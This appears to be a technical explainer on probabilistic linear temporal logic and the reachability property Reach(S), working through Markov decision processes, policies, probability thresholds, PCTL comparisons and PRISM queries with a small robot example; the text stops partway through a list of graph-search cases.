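# Probabilistic linear temporal logic (PLTL) and the reachability property Reach(S) for specifying agent behaviour

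## Agents, runs and temporal formulas: the background

Probabilistic linear temporal logic (PLTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on systems that involve chance. A PLTL formula combines a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula with a bound on the probability that it is true, such as "at least 0.9". The LTL formula is true or false of a single course of events. For example, it might state that a robot eventually reaches its charging station, or that the robot never enters the stairwell. The LTL formula used most often in PLTL is Reach(S), which is also one of the simplest. It is true when the system at some point enters a state in a chosen set S, which may contain states the designer wants the system to reach or states it should avoid.

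Computer scientists first used LTL to verify programs. LTL formulas now serve as goals for robots and learning software, and as criteria for evaluating what these agents did.

### Requirements on runs, rewards for steps

A behaviour specification states what an agent must do over time, precisely enough for a program to check. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) uses declarative specifications, which fix the outcome and leave a planner to work out how to achieve it.

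In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, and its goal is usually specified with rewards instead of a formula. The designer assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the agent learns to collect the largest total it can, with later rewards counting for less. The 2023 paper *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares the two kinds of goal. Under a reward function of this type, an agent's score is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Under an LTL formula, the score is the formula's expected truth value over the agent's runs, which equals the probability that a run satisfies the formula, since a truth value is either 1 or 0.

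One reason to prefer a temporal formula to a reward is that reward values are awkward to choose. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older complaint about having to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. It also proves that some tasks can't be captured by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. Such tasks exist whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite stretches of behaviour. In one example, the agent has two states with two actions in each, which gives four deterministic policies. The designer accepts all of them except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any Markov reward that makes the three accepted policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too.

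This limit is less serious than it sounds, because the example only holds if the accepted policies must all be equally good as well as better than the rejected one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing new states can resolve a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. LTL also has some limits of this sort. The same paper discusses two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other. No LTL formula can separate them either, because they produce exactly the same runs.

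The better argument for temporal formulas is probably that they are closer to how people state tasks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares them with reward machines, finite automata that give rewards according to what the agent has done so far. An LTL formula specifies what should happen rather than a procedure for rewarding the agent. The same work says reward machines are as expressive as regular expressions and therefore less expressive than LTL, because they cannot express requirements on an infinite sequence, such as returning to base again and again.

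### States, actions and policies

The usual model of an agent in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a set of actions. For each action available in a state, it gives a probability distribution over the next state. States also carry labels, which are simple facts such as "goal" or "hazard", and formulas refer to the world only through these labels. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) uses the example of a robot in a small grid world. When the robot tries to go east from one cell, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

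An even smaller robot brings out most of the difficulties. It starts in state s and wants to get to a target, t. There is also a dead end, d. In s it has three actions:

- "dash" takes it to t with probability 0.9 and to d with probability 0.1;
- "careful" takes it to t with probability 0.5 and leaves it in s with probability 0.5;
- "wait" leaves it in s.

Once in t or d, the robot stays there for ever. Each state carries its own name as a label.

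A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) uses "adversary", which suits verification because the unresolved choices there may represent an unknown environment or the order in which concurrent processes act. In this report, the agent makes those choices.

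In general, a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability for each available action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy always picks a single action, while a randomised one may choose between several at random. The robot has a choice of action only in s, so it has three memoryless deterministic policies: always dash, always careful, and always wait. "Be careful once, and dash if that fails" needs memory, because the robot does different things in the same state. "Toss a fair coin between dash and careful whenever in s" is memoryless but randomised.

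Once a policy fixes every choice in an MDP, only chance remains, so the result is a Markov chain. Under "always dash", the chain moves from s to t with probability 0.9 and to d with probability 0.1. A policy with memory also gives a Markov chain, but its states must record the memory, so "in s, first try" and "in s, after one failure" are separate states. Forejt and colleagues build the chain for an arbitrary policy from complete histories, which makes it infinite. A finite chain is enough if the policy has finite memory.

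### Runs and their probabilities

A run is an infinite sequence of states that the agent and its environment produce together. Runs are also commonly called paths or traces, though a trace can be finite. A run is infinite even when nothing more happens. For example, a robot that dashes successfully produces the run s t t t …, with t repeating forever.

A single infinite run often has probability zero, so the standard construction assigns probabilities to sets of runs, starting from finite beginnings. The probability of a beginning is the product of its step probabilities, so under "always careful" the beginning s s t has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The set of all infinite runs that start with s s t, called a cylinder, gets the same probability. Adding the probabilities of disjoint cylinders and taking complements extends the assignment to far more complicated sets of runs. In a three-state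 chain that Forejt and colleagues work through, the run that cycles through all three states forever has probability 0, but the chain visits its success state with probability 1.

An MDP assigns probabilities to sets of runs only when combined with a policy, so "the probability that the robot reaches t" is undefined without one.

| Policy | Runs it allows | Probability of reaching t |
|---|---|---|
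| always dash | s t t t … and s d d d … | 0.9 |
| always careful | s t t t …, s s t t …, s s s t … and so on, and also s s s s … | 1 |
| always wait | s s s s … | 0 |

In the middle row, the chances of arriving after one step, two steps, three steps and so on are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ..., which sum to 1. The run in which the robot stays in s for ever is still possible, because another failure is possible at every step, but its probability is 0, whereas under "always wait" it is 1.

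The other two policies fall in between. Being careful once and then dashing reaches t with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. With the coin, each turn in s leads to t with probability 0.7, to d with 0.05 and back to s with 0.25. The robot therefore eventually reaches t with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.05) = 14/15, or about 0.933.

### Linear temporal logic

LTL builds its formulas from labels, the ordinary connectives "not", "or" and "and", and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). The grammar fits on one line. With p for any label, as Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, write it:

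φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is true or false of a whole run, and the rules work from the first state onwards:

- p is true if the first state carries the label p.
- X φ is true if φ is true of the run from its second state on.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some position and φ is true at every position before it. The position may be the very first, but ψ does have to come about.
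- F φ (eventually) abbreviates "true U φ": φ is true at some position, now or later.
- G φ (always) abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: φ is true at every position.

Some authors write ◇ for F and □ for G. Applied to three of the robot's runs, the operators give these values:

| Formula | s t t t … | s d d d … | s s s s … |
|---|---|---|---|
| X t | true | false | false |
| F t | true | false | false |
| G ¬d | true | false | true |
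| s U t | true | false | false |
| G F s | false | false | true |

The formula in the last line, G F s, nests F inside G. It means that at every position the run is visiting s or will visit it later, so the run visits s infinitely often.

Practical missions draw on a fairly small stock of such formulas. Menghi and colleagues distilled 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and found that these patterns could generate 1,154 of 1,251 specifications from development environments and research papers. For a robot in an office building, F dock means that it eventually gets to the dock (*reaching*), and G ¬stairs means that it never enters the stairwell (*avoiding*). The formula (¬office) U kitchen means that it stays out of the office until it has been to the kitchen (*ordering*), and G F base means that it keeps coming back to base (*repeating*). *Grounding Complex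 Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) pairs formulas like these with everyday commands. For example, an order to keep visiting a post office and a shoe-repair shop becomes a G F formula for each place. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still takes its templates from the catalogue of Menghi and colleagues and from an older one for software.

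Ordering is easy to get wrong in a temporal formula. Menghi and colleagues start from the request that a robot "visit the kitchen and the office", which leaves open whether the order matters. If the kitchen must come first, an engineer might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen and then to the office again also satisfies this formula. To forbid the early office visit, the engineer has to add (¬office) U kitchen. The looser formula is sometimes enough. Roy and colleagues describe an agent that should collect coffee and deliver it, F(coffee ∧ F office), and walking through the office beforehand does no harm in that case.

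### Reach(S)

Reach(S) is the F pattern applied to a set of states S. It is written F S, where S also serves as a label that is true in exactly those states. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to study accidents. In its leading example, the agent is a car and S is the set of states in which it has hit a pedestrian. The negation of Reach(S) is G ¬S, the property of avoiding S.

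For the robot, Reach({t}) is F t, which treats arriving at the first step the same as arriving at the thousandth. A discounted reward also depends on when the robot arrives. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for entering t, multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. "Always dash" has an expected reward of 0.9, since it arrives at the first step or not at all. "Always careful" has an expected reward of 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ), which is about 0.95 when γ = 0.95 and about 0.83 when γ = 0.8. Careful has the higher expected reward when γ is above 8/9, and dash does when γ is below it. Careful is always better by the probability of F t, which is 1 for careful and 0.9 for dash. The undiscounted reward gives the same ranking, so the disagreement comes entirely from discounting. A designer who cares about speed may want to discount, but for one who only cares whether the robot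 arrives, discounting makes the amount of risk the robot takes depend on a technical parameter.

Every LTL formula defines a set of runs in this way, and *An Efficient Synthesis Algorithm for Parametric Markov Chains Against Linear Time Properties* (2016) notes that this set always has a probability under a fixed policy. A PLTL formula can therefore put a bound on that probability. For example, the robot satisfies P≥0.9[F t] if it always dashes or is always careful, but not if it waits.

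### Other logics called PLTL

A good deal of work uses "PLTL" for logics that have nothing to do with probability. In *Clausal Temporal Resolution* the P stands for "propositional", and the logic is ordinary LTL. In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* it stands for "past", and the logic adds operators such as "previously" and "since". These operators make no new properties expressible, but some formulas are exponentially longer without them. *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026) still uses PLTL for LTL with past. It also uses PCTL for computation tree logic with past, although in probabilistic verification PCTL means *probabilistic* computation tree logic.

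PLTL can also stand for parametric LTL. In *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games*, Zimmermann (2011) uses the name for LTL with operators such as F≤x ("within x steps"), where x is a variable whose value an algorithm must find. Chakraborty and Katoen (2014) combine the parametric and probabilistic readings in *Parametric LTL on Markov Chains*, where they look for the values of x at which a Markov chain satisfies such a formula with a given probability.

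Even among probabilistic logics, "PLTL" has more than one meaning. A survey, *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), uses it for Probabilistic Propositional Temporal Logic, a logic for reasoning about how probable a future event is given the information available now. For agents in MDPs, the relevant PLTL places a single probability bound on an LTL formula, as in Roy and colleagues and in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012). The notation is usually the quickest way to tell which meaning is intended, since a P with a number attached indicates probability, Y or S ("yesterday", "since") indicates the past, and a variable under F or G indicates parameters.

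## From LTL to PLTL: every run, probability one, probability thresholds (1977–1998)

Linear temporal logic had no probabilities when Pnueli (1977) introduced it to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. He modelled a program as a set of states, one of them initial, and a relation that lists which states can follow which. A state may have several successors, so a program can have many executions, and it is correct only if all of them meet the requirement. He had ordinary software in mind, especially operating systems and other programs that never halt, but he noted that the model also covers programs that drive robots.

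### Every run

Pnueli reduced most correctness requirements to two kinds. An invariance holds at every moment of every execution. For example, two processes must never be in their critical sections (code that only one process may run at a time) simultaneously. An eventuality requires that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows, as when an operating system grants every request. In today's notation these are G p and G(p → F q), where p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q. The robot's goal F t is an eventuality that applies from the first state.

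By Pnueli's standard, no policy achieves F t for the robot. "Always dash" fails because of the run s d d d …, and "always careful" fails because of the run s s s s …, even though that run has probability 0. Every other policy fails too, since any action can fail to take the robot to t. Requiring a formula to hold on every run amounts to letting an opponent choose each outcome, in which case being careful is no better than waiting.

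Requiring an eventuality to hold on every execution also limits how long it can take, provided each state has only finitely many successors. For each starting state, there is then a number n such that every execution reaches the goal within n steps. Pnueli used this fact to prove that his rules for eventualities are complete. "Always careful" has no such limit. It needs two attempts on average, but the robot is still in s after n attempts with probability 0.5ⁿ, which is never zero.

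An invariance such as G ¬d holds with probability 1 (almost surely) only if it holds on every possible run (surely). If some possible run violates G ¬d, it enters d after finitely many steps, and a finite sequence of possible steps always has positive probability. The run s s s s … violates F t, but no finite beginning of it does, because the robot could still reach t later. Eventualities, which include most of the goals anyone would give an agent, can therefore hold with probability 1 without holding on every run.

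### Correctness with probability 1

This gap became a practical problem when programmers started using randomness in programs deliberately. In *Probabilistic verification*, Pnueli and Zuck (1993) point out that some problems in concurrent programming have no efficient deterministic solution, and others have no deterministic solution at all.

For example, suppose two identical robots have to break a tie at a doorway wide enough for one. If both run the same deterministic program from the same state, they make the same move every time, so either both step forward or both hold back. If each robot instead tosses a fair coin in each round to choose its move, their moves differ with probability 0.5, and then one of them gets through. The probability that they are still stuck after ten rounds is 1/1,024, and the probability that they stay stuck for ever is 0. But a run in which the coins always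 match is possible, so the randomised program fails F through on the every-run standard, as the deterministic one does.

In the 1980s, researchers responded by weakening the standard so that a randomised program counts as correct if almost all of its runs satisfy the formula, that is, if the formula holds with probability 1. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, trace this definition to Lehmann and Shelah in 1982 and to an early version of Hart and Sharir's *Probabilistic Propositional Temporal Logics* (1986).

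In a concurrent program, several processes run side by side, and the probabilities of which one moves next are unknown. The usual model is essentially an MDP whose policy, here called a scheduler, chooses the next process. The program is correct if the formula has probability 1 under every scheduler. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis credit this worst-case definition to Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, and to a 1986 paper by Pnueli and Zuck. Vardi also proved that every LTL formula has a probability under each scheduler, which the definition requires.

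Methods for checking the new standard soon followed. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (1986), Vardi and Wolper turned the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the executions satisfying it, and extended this approach to probabilistic concurrent programs. Pnueli and Zuck gave a procedure for a restricted temporal logic.

For the robot, the new standard separates "always careful", which satisfies F t with probability 1, from "always wait". The MDP still fails, because the standard must hold for every scheduler, including the one that always waits.

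### Why the exact probabilities don't matter

Hart and Sharir designed their logics for reasoning about programs without using the values of the transition probabilities. This is possible because, in a finite Markov chain, whether a formula holds with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible.

Suppose a chain has n states and can still reach t from every state it can visit before t. The shortest route to t from any such state has fewer than n steps, so the chain follows it with probability at least q = pⁿ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the chain. Until it reaches t, the chain therefore has probability at least q of reaching it within the next n steps, whatever has happened so far. The probability of missing t in k successive blocks of n steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, so F t holds with probability 1.

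Conversely, suppose that, before visiting t, the chain can reach a state with no route to t. It does so with positive probability and then never visits t, so F t has probability below 1. Both halves of the argument depend only on which transitions are possible. A similar argument covers every other LTL formula, because a finite chain almost surely enters a group of states, never leaves it, and visits every state in it infinitely often.

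This makes the standard robust, since a verifier doesn't have to estimate probabilities accurately, but it also means the standard ignores large differences in performance. If each careful attempt succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, F t would still have probability 1, though the robot would need 1,000 attempts on average. "Always dash" fails just as "always wait" does, though dashing reaches t nine times out of ten.

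Infinite chains behave differently. Suppose the robot's battery fades, so that its first careful attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, its second with 1/9, its third with 1/16 and so on. The possible moves are the same as before, but the probability of staying in s for ever is now 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2. Hart and Sharir therefore define two logics. The first covers finite models and suits sequential programs. The second covers infinite models whose transition probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number, which excludes the fading battery. It suits concurrent programs, where a scheduler with unlimited memory can turn a finite program into an infinite chain.

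Even with such a minimum, the exact transition probabilities can matter for a particular policy. Suppose an agent tosses a coin repeatedly and stops as soon as heads outnumber tails. It stops with probability 1 if the coin is fair, but only with probability 2/3 if heads has probability 0.4. The MDP is finite, but the policy must keep a count that can grow without limit. In a finite MDP, which transitions are possible determines whether *every* policy satisfies a formula with probability 1 and whether *some* policy does, but not always whether a particular policy does.

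### Fairness as a substitute for probability

LTL can also exclude runs like s s s s … by adding an assumption. Pnueli's 1977 model already assumes that scheduling is fair, meaning that no processor waits forever while it is able to move. Without this assumption, almost no eventuality would hold of a concurrent program, since the scheduler could never run one of the processes.

The same trick works for chance. For the robot that is always careful, a suitable assumption is

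G F s → G F (s ∧ X t)

In words, if the robot is in s infinitely often, then it moves from s to t infinitely often. The run s s s s … violates this condition, because the robot stays in s forever and never moves to t. Every other run visits s only finitely many times, so it satisfies the condition, and it also satisfies F t. So every *fair* run reaches t, and this claim can be expressed in LTL without probabilities.

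But fairness only approximates probability 1. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin for ever. By the block argument above, it almost surely gets three heads in a row, since each new set of three tosses has a 1/8 chance of being all heads. The run that repeats "heads, heads, tails, tails" for ever never contains three heads in a row. Yet it is fair, because both heads and tails follow heads infinitely often, and both follow tails infinitely often. A stronger fairness assumption based on the last two tosses instead of the last one would exclude this run, but some other run that satisfies it would avoid four heads in a row. A long enough history works for any given formula, but no fixed length works for all formulas.

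Fairness also can't express degrees of success. "Always dash" passes through s only once, so a fairness assumption, which concerns what happens infinitely often, has no effect on it. The failed run s d d d … is fair, so the verdict on dashing is still simply "no".

The fairness assumptions for the robot and the coin were about chance. Pnueli's original assumption was about choices, and it is useful even when probabilities are available. A policy is fair if, whenever an action is available infinitely often, the policy takes it infinitely often. "Always wait" is therefore unfair. A fair policy must dash at some point, and dashing always takes the robot out of s. The robot can then miss t only if the dash fails, so the lowest probability of F t is 0.9 over fair policies, compared with 0 over all policies. In 1998, Baier and Kwiatkowska built this idea into a logic with probability bounds by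 applying the bounds only to fair policies.

Fairness is a much more doubtful assumption when an agent makes the choices than when a scheduler does. A scheduler that never runs one of its processes is broken, so a verifier loses little by ignoring that case. But an agent waiting for ever may be exactly the failure that the designer wants to detect.

### Probability thresholds

The remaining step is to let the required probability be something other than 1. A PLTL formula has the form

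P⋈p[φ]

where φ is an LTL formula, p is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* also allows =. A Markov chain satisfies the formula if the probability of φ, over runs from the initial state, meets the bound. The standard of the 1980s is the special case P≥1[φ].

Here are four of the robot's policies under the different standards for F t:

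| Policy | F t on every run | P≥1[F t] | P≥0.95[F t] | P≥0.9[F t] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always careful | no | yes | yes | yes |
| careful once, then dash | no | no | yes | yes |
| always dash | no | no | no | yes |
| always wait | no | no | no | no |

The every-run standard is not a special case of PLTL. "Always careful" satisfies even the strictest bound, P≥1[F t], but fails the every-run standard. Raising the threshold on F t therefore can't guarantee a deadline, so a designer who needs one has to write it into the formula. For example, t ∨ X t ∨ X X t means the robot arrives within two steps, and "always careful" satisfies it with probability 0.75.

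Many specifications need more than one bound. Roy and colleagues use an extension of PLTL that joins bounded formulas with "and" and "or". It needs no "not", because on a Markov chain the negation of P≥p[φ] is just P<p[φ]. They illustrate it with an agent in an office that has to deliver coffee without walking into a decoration:

P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration]

It is easy to read too much into this formula. Each half may fail in 10% of runs, and these need not be the same runs. In the worst case, the agent delivers the coffee without touching the decoration in only 80% of runs. A designer who wants a clean delivery at least 90% of the time has to put both requirements under a single bound:

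P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration]

In LTL, requiring two formulas separately on every run is the same as requiring their conjunction on every run. The same is true at probability 1, because two failures of probability 0 add up to 0. The two requirements can differ only when a specification allows a nonzero probability of failure.

### Every policy or some policy

A PLTL formula is true or false of a Markov chain. An MDP gives a different chain for each policy, so a formula about an MDP also needs a quantifier over policies. The two extreme values of the probability are

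P_min(φ) = inf over all policies π of P_π(φ)

P_max(φ) = sup over all policies π of P_π(φ)

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* defines satisfaction in the way usual in verification, so that an MDP satisfies P⋈p[φ] if *every* policy meets the bound. Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Probabilistic model checking with PRISM*, contrasts verification with synthesis. In synthesis the question is whether *some* policy meets the bound, and the answer should come with such a policy. The extreme values answer both questions:

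| Formula | True for every policy if | True for some policy if |
|---|---|---|
| P≥p[φ] | P_min(φ) ≥ p | P_max(φ) ≥ p |
| P≤p[φ] | P_max(φ) ≤ p | P_min(φ) ≤ p |

The last column is correct only if some policy attains the extreme value. In a finite MDP, such a policy always exists for LTL formulas, and as Roy and colleagues note, finite memory is enough.

For the robot, verification of P≥0.95[F t] fails because P_min(F t) is 0, since the robot might always wait. Synthesis succeeds because P_max(F t) is 1, since the robot might always be careful. Other policies also satisfy the formula. Being careful once and then dashing reaches t with probability exactly 0.95, as does the memoryless policy that, whenever the robot is in s, is careful with probability 2/3 and dashes with probability 1/3.

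The right quantifier depends on what the choices in the model represent. The designer wants a guarantee for all choices if they belong to an unknown environment, but needs only one good policy if they belong to an agent that no one has programmed yet. Once the agent has a fixed policy π, its behaviour is a Markov chain, so neither quantifier is needed and the only relevant number is P_π(φ).

The quantifier makes negation treacherous. Consider three ways to deny that the robot satisfies P≥0.95[F t] as an MDP:

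- Denying the whole claim means that at least one policy reaches t with a probability below 0.95. This is true, since waiting does.
- Negating the bound gives P<0.95[F t], which means that every policy reaches t with a probability below 0.95. This is false, since being careful doesn't.
- Negating the LTL formula gives P≥0.95[G ¬t], which means that every policy avoids t with a probability of at least 0.95. This is also false, and it would be a much stronger claim than the other two.

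On a single chain the first two coincide, but the third still differs. "Always dash" reaches t with probability 0.9 and misses it with probability 0.1, so it satisfies neither P≥0.95[F t] nor P≥0.95[G ¬t], although every single run satisfies exactly one of F t and G ¬t.

Negation can safely turn a question about some policy into one about all policies. Some policy satisfies φ with probability at least p exactly when it is false that all policies satisfy φ with probability below p, so a program that answers one question can answer the other. Likewise, P_max(F t) = 1 − P_min(G ¬t), because a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching t minimizes the probability of avoiding it.

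Synthesis with several bounds is hard because a single policy has to meet all of them. Suppose the robot must satisfy P≥0.95[F t] and also P≥0.6[X t], which requires it to arrive at the first step with a probability of at least 0.6. If it starts with a dash, F t has probability 0.9, which is too low. If it starts carefully, X t has probability 0.5, which is also too low. But if it dashes first with probability 0.3 and is otherwise careful from then on, X t has probability 0.62 and F t has probability 0.97. A random first move therefore meets both bounds, which no deterministic policy can do. If the designer raises the bound on X t to 0.8, the robot has to dash first with a probability of at least 0.75, which limits the probability of F t to at most 0.925. No policy then meets both bounds, although each can easily be met alone.

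### PCTL: a bound on every temporal operator

PLTL has a close relative in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. It descends from computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas are true or false of states instead of runs. In CTL every temporal operator comes with a quantifier, "on every run from here" or "on some run from here". PCTL replaces the quantifier with a probability bound, which is why Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, calls the bound the probabilistic counterpart of CTL's quantifiers. The core grammar has two levels:

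Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p[ψ]

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ

Here a is any label, Φ is a formula about a state and ψ is a formula about a run. The operators X and U apply only to state formulas, so one temporal operator can appear inside another only with a bound between them.

For plain reachability this makes no difference, and P≥0.95[F t] belongs to both logics. The difference shows up as soon as a task has two stages. Consider a Markov chain with four states, each carrying its own name as a label:

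- from s, the agent goes to a with probability 0.7 and to b with probability 0.3;
- from a, it goes to b with probability 0.6 and to a dead end with probability 0.4;
- from b, it goes to a with probability 0.5 and to the dead end with probability 0.5.

The task is to visit a and later b, which in LTL is F(a ∧ F b). The agent can succeed in two ways. It can go straight to a and then to b, with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, or it can start with b, go on to a and return to b, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The total is 0.51, so the chain satisfies P≥0.5[F(a ∧ F b)].

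PCTL doesn't allow this formula, because the inner F has no bound of its own. The nearest PCTL formula is

P≥0.5[F(a ∧ P≥r[F b])]

for some number r. To evaluate it, start from the inside. In state a, the probability of reaching b is 0.6. If r is 0.6 or less, the inner formula is true in a, and the outer formula concerns the probability of ever visiting a. That is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If r is above 0.6, the inner formula is false in a, no state satisfies a ∧ P≥r[F b], and the probability is 0. Moving r from 0.60 to 0.61 takes the result from 0.85 to 0, and no value of r gives 0.51.

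Both numbers are correct, but they are probabilities of different events. The PLTL formula gives the probability that the agent visits a and then b, while the PCTL formula gives the probability that it reaches a at a time when b is likely enough to follow. The 0.85 therefore includes runs, with a total probability of 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, in which the agent visits a but never reaches b afterwards. For a delivery task, the designer almost certainly wants the PLTL formula.

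### What a nested bound can express

Prospects are sometimes exactly what matters, and then PLTL falls short. Suppose a designer wants to limit the risk at each step, so that as long as the robot hasn't crashed, its next step leads to a crash with a probability of at most 0.05. In PCTL this is

P≥1[G(crash ∨ P≤0.05[X crash])]

To see that PLTL can't express it, compare two robots that walk down a corridor.

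The first robot always enters the same corridor. At the end, it crashes with probability 0.05 and gets out with probability 0.95.

The second robot enters one of two corridors, both labelled "corridor". With probability 0.95 it takes the one that always leads out, and with probability 0.05 the one that always leads to a crash.

The first robot satisfies the requirement, because no step has a crash risk above 0.05. The second violates it, because the last step in the bad corridor always leads to a crash. But both robots produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities: start, corridor, exit with probability 0.95, and start, corridor, crash with probability 0.05. Every LTL formula therefore has the same probability for both robots, so no PLTL formula or combination of PLTL formulas distinguishes them.

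The distinction matters to a designer who wants agents to stay out of hopeless situations, but not to one who only counts crashes. The second robot could in principle notice that it is in the bad corridor and turn back, while the first gets no warning before it crashes.

The proof depends on the shared label. If the bad corridor had its own label, the PLTL formula P≥1[G ¬bad] would separate the robots. More generally, when the chain is known, the designer can work out which states satisfy an inner bound, give them a new label and use this label in a PLTL formula. But if the probabilities change, the designer has to redo the labelling, whereas the PCTL formula stays the same.

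Some nested bounds also add less than they appear to. In PCTL, "the robot always keeps at least a 0.9 chance of getting back to base" is P≥1[G P≥0.9[F base]]. On a finite Markov chain, this means that every state the robot can reach has a route to base. By the earlier block argument, the robot then returns with probability 1, and keeps returning for ever. The formula is therefore equivalent to the PLTL formula P≥1[G F base], and replacing 0.9 with any other positive probability would not change its meaning.

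In an MDP, every PCTL bound ranges over all ways of making the choices, including the inner bounds, as Katoen notes. An inner P≥0.9[F t] is true in s only if every policy from s onwards reaches t with probability at least 0.9. For the robot it is false, since the robot could start waiting, even if its actual policy is always to be careful. So a nested bound on an MDP doesn't describe the agent's probabilities under its own policy. To describe those, one has to fix the policy first and evaluate the formula on the resulting chain, where the inner bound is true in s.

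PCTL* allows a probability bound on any LTL formula, as PLTL does, and allows bounded formulas inside other formulas, as PCTL does. It can therefore express both P≥0.5[F(a ∧ F b)] and the limit on crash risk. PLTL consists of the PCTL* formulas that place a single bound on an ordinary LTL formula. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, gave algorithms for both PCTL and PCTL* on systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic behaviour.

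### Who introduced the threshold?

Later papers disagree about where PLTL comes from. Some cite Pnueli's 1977 paper, while Roy and colleagues credit Vardi's paper of 1985.

Pnueli can be the source of only the temporal part of PLTL. His systems have possible transitions but no probabilities, and he counts a system as correct only if every execution meets the specification. Even the grammar with X and U that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use comes from papers of 1980 and 1981.

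The credit to Vardi is better founded, but he seems to deserve it more for probabilistic LTL in general than for the threshold. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis cite him for the model with schedulers, the proof that LTL formulas have probabilities in that model, and the requirement that a formula hold with probability 1 in the worst case. They keep that requirement in their own 1995 definition of correctness. They also show how to compute the exact probability of a formula when a program involves chance but no scheduling choices, and that probability can then be compared with a threshold.

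PCTL made probability thresholds part of the formula itself, and PCTL* extended them to arbitrary LTL formulas. The modern PLTL formula therefore seems to combine Vardi's question about the probability of an LTL formula with the bound that Hansson and Jonsson built into PCTL.

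## Reach(S): how it is written and computed

A probability threshold is useful only if the probability can be computed, and there are several ways to compute it for Reach(S). These methods also apply to other LTL formulas, because checking any of them on an MDP reduces to a Reach(S) problem on a larger MDP.

### The property and its PRISM queries

Reach(S), or F S, also has a step-bounded form, F≤k S, which holds if the run enters S within k steps. For example, F≤2 t abbreviates t ∨ X t ∨ X X t. Under any policy, the probability of avoiding S, written G ¬S, is 1 minus the probability of F S.

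Any run that reaches S reaches it after finitely many steps, so the probability of F S under a policy is the limit of the probability of F≤k S as k grows. Most algorithms for Reach(S) build on this.

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and works out whether the model satisfies the formula. PRISM is a widely used model checker for probabilistic models. Under the rules in PRISM's *Property Specification*, the user describes S with a label in quotation marks or with a condition on the model's variables, such as `num_errors > 5`. Here are some queries about the robot, with their answers:

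| Question | PRISM query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best chance of ever reaching t? | `Pmax=? [ F "t" ]` | 1 |
| What is the worst chance? | `Pmin=? [ F "t" ]` | 0 |
| What is the best chance of reaching t within two steps? | `Pmax=? [ F<=2 "t" ]` | 0.95 |
| What is the highest risk of ever reaching the dead end? | `Pmax=? [ F "d" ]` | 0.1 |
| What is the lowest chance of avoiding it? | `Pmin=? [ G !"d" ]` | 0.9 |
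| Does every policy reach t with probability at least 0.9? | `P>=0.9 [ F "t" ]` | false |

The last query returns "false" because a bound in PRISM applies to every policy. To find out whether some policy meets the bound, the user asks for `Pmax` instead. PRISM's `multi` query checks whether a single policy meets several bounds at once. For example, `multi(P>=0.95 [ F "t" ], P<=0.01 [ F "d" ])` is true because the robot can always be careful.

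The two extreme values, P_min and P_max, also define the scale for the intention-quotient, which measures how far an agent's policy favours an outcome. The quotient runs from 0 at P_min to 1 at P_max.

### Finding the zeros and ones

Model checkers usually start with the states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. As with the probability-1 standard of the 1980s, these depend only on which transitions are possible, so a graph search can find them. Forejt and colleagues give a search for each of the four cases:

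- **P_max = 0.** Start with the set S and keep adding states that have some action with a chance of entering the set. The states that remain outside have no route to S.
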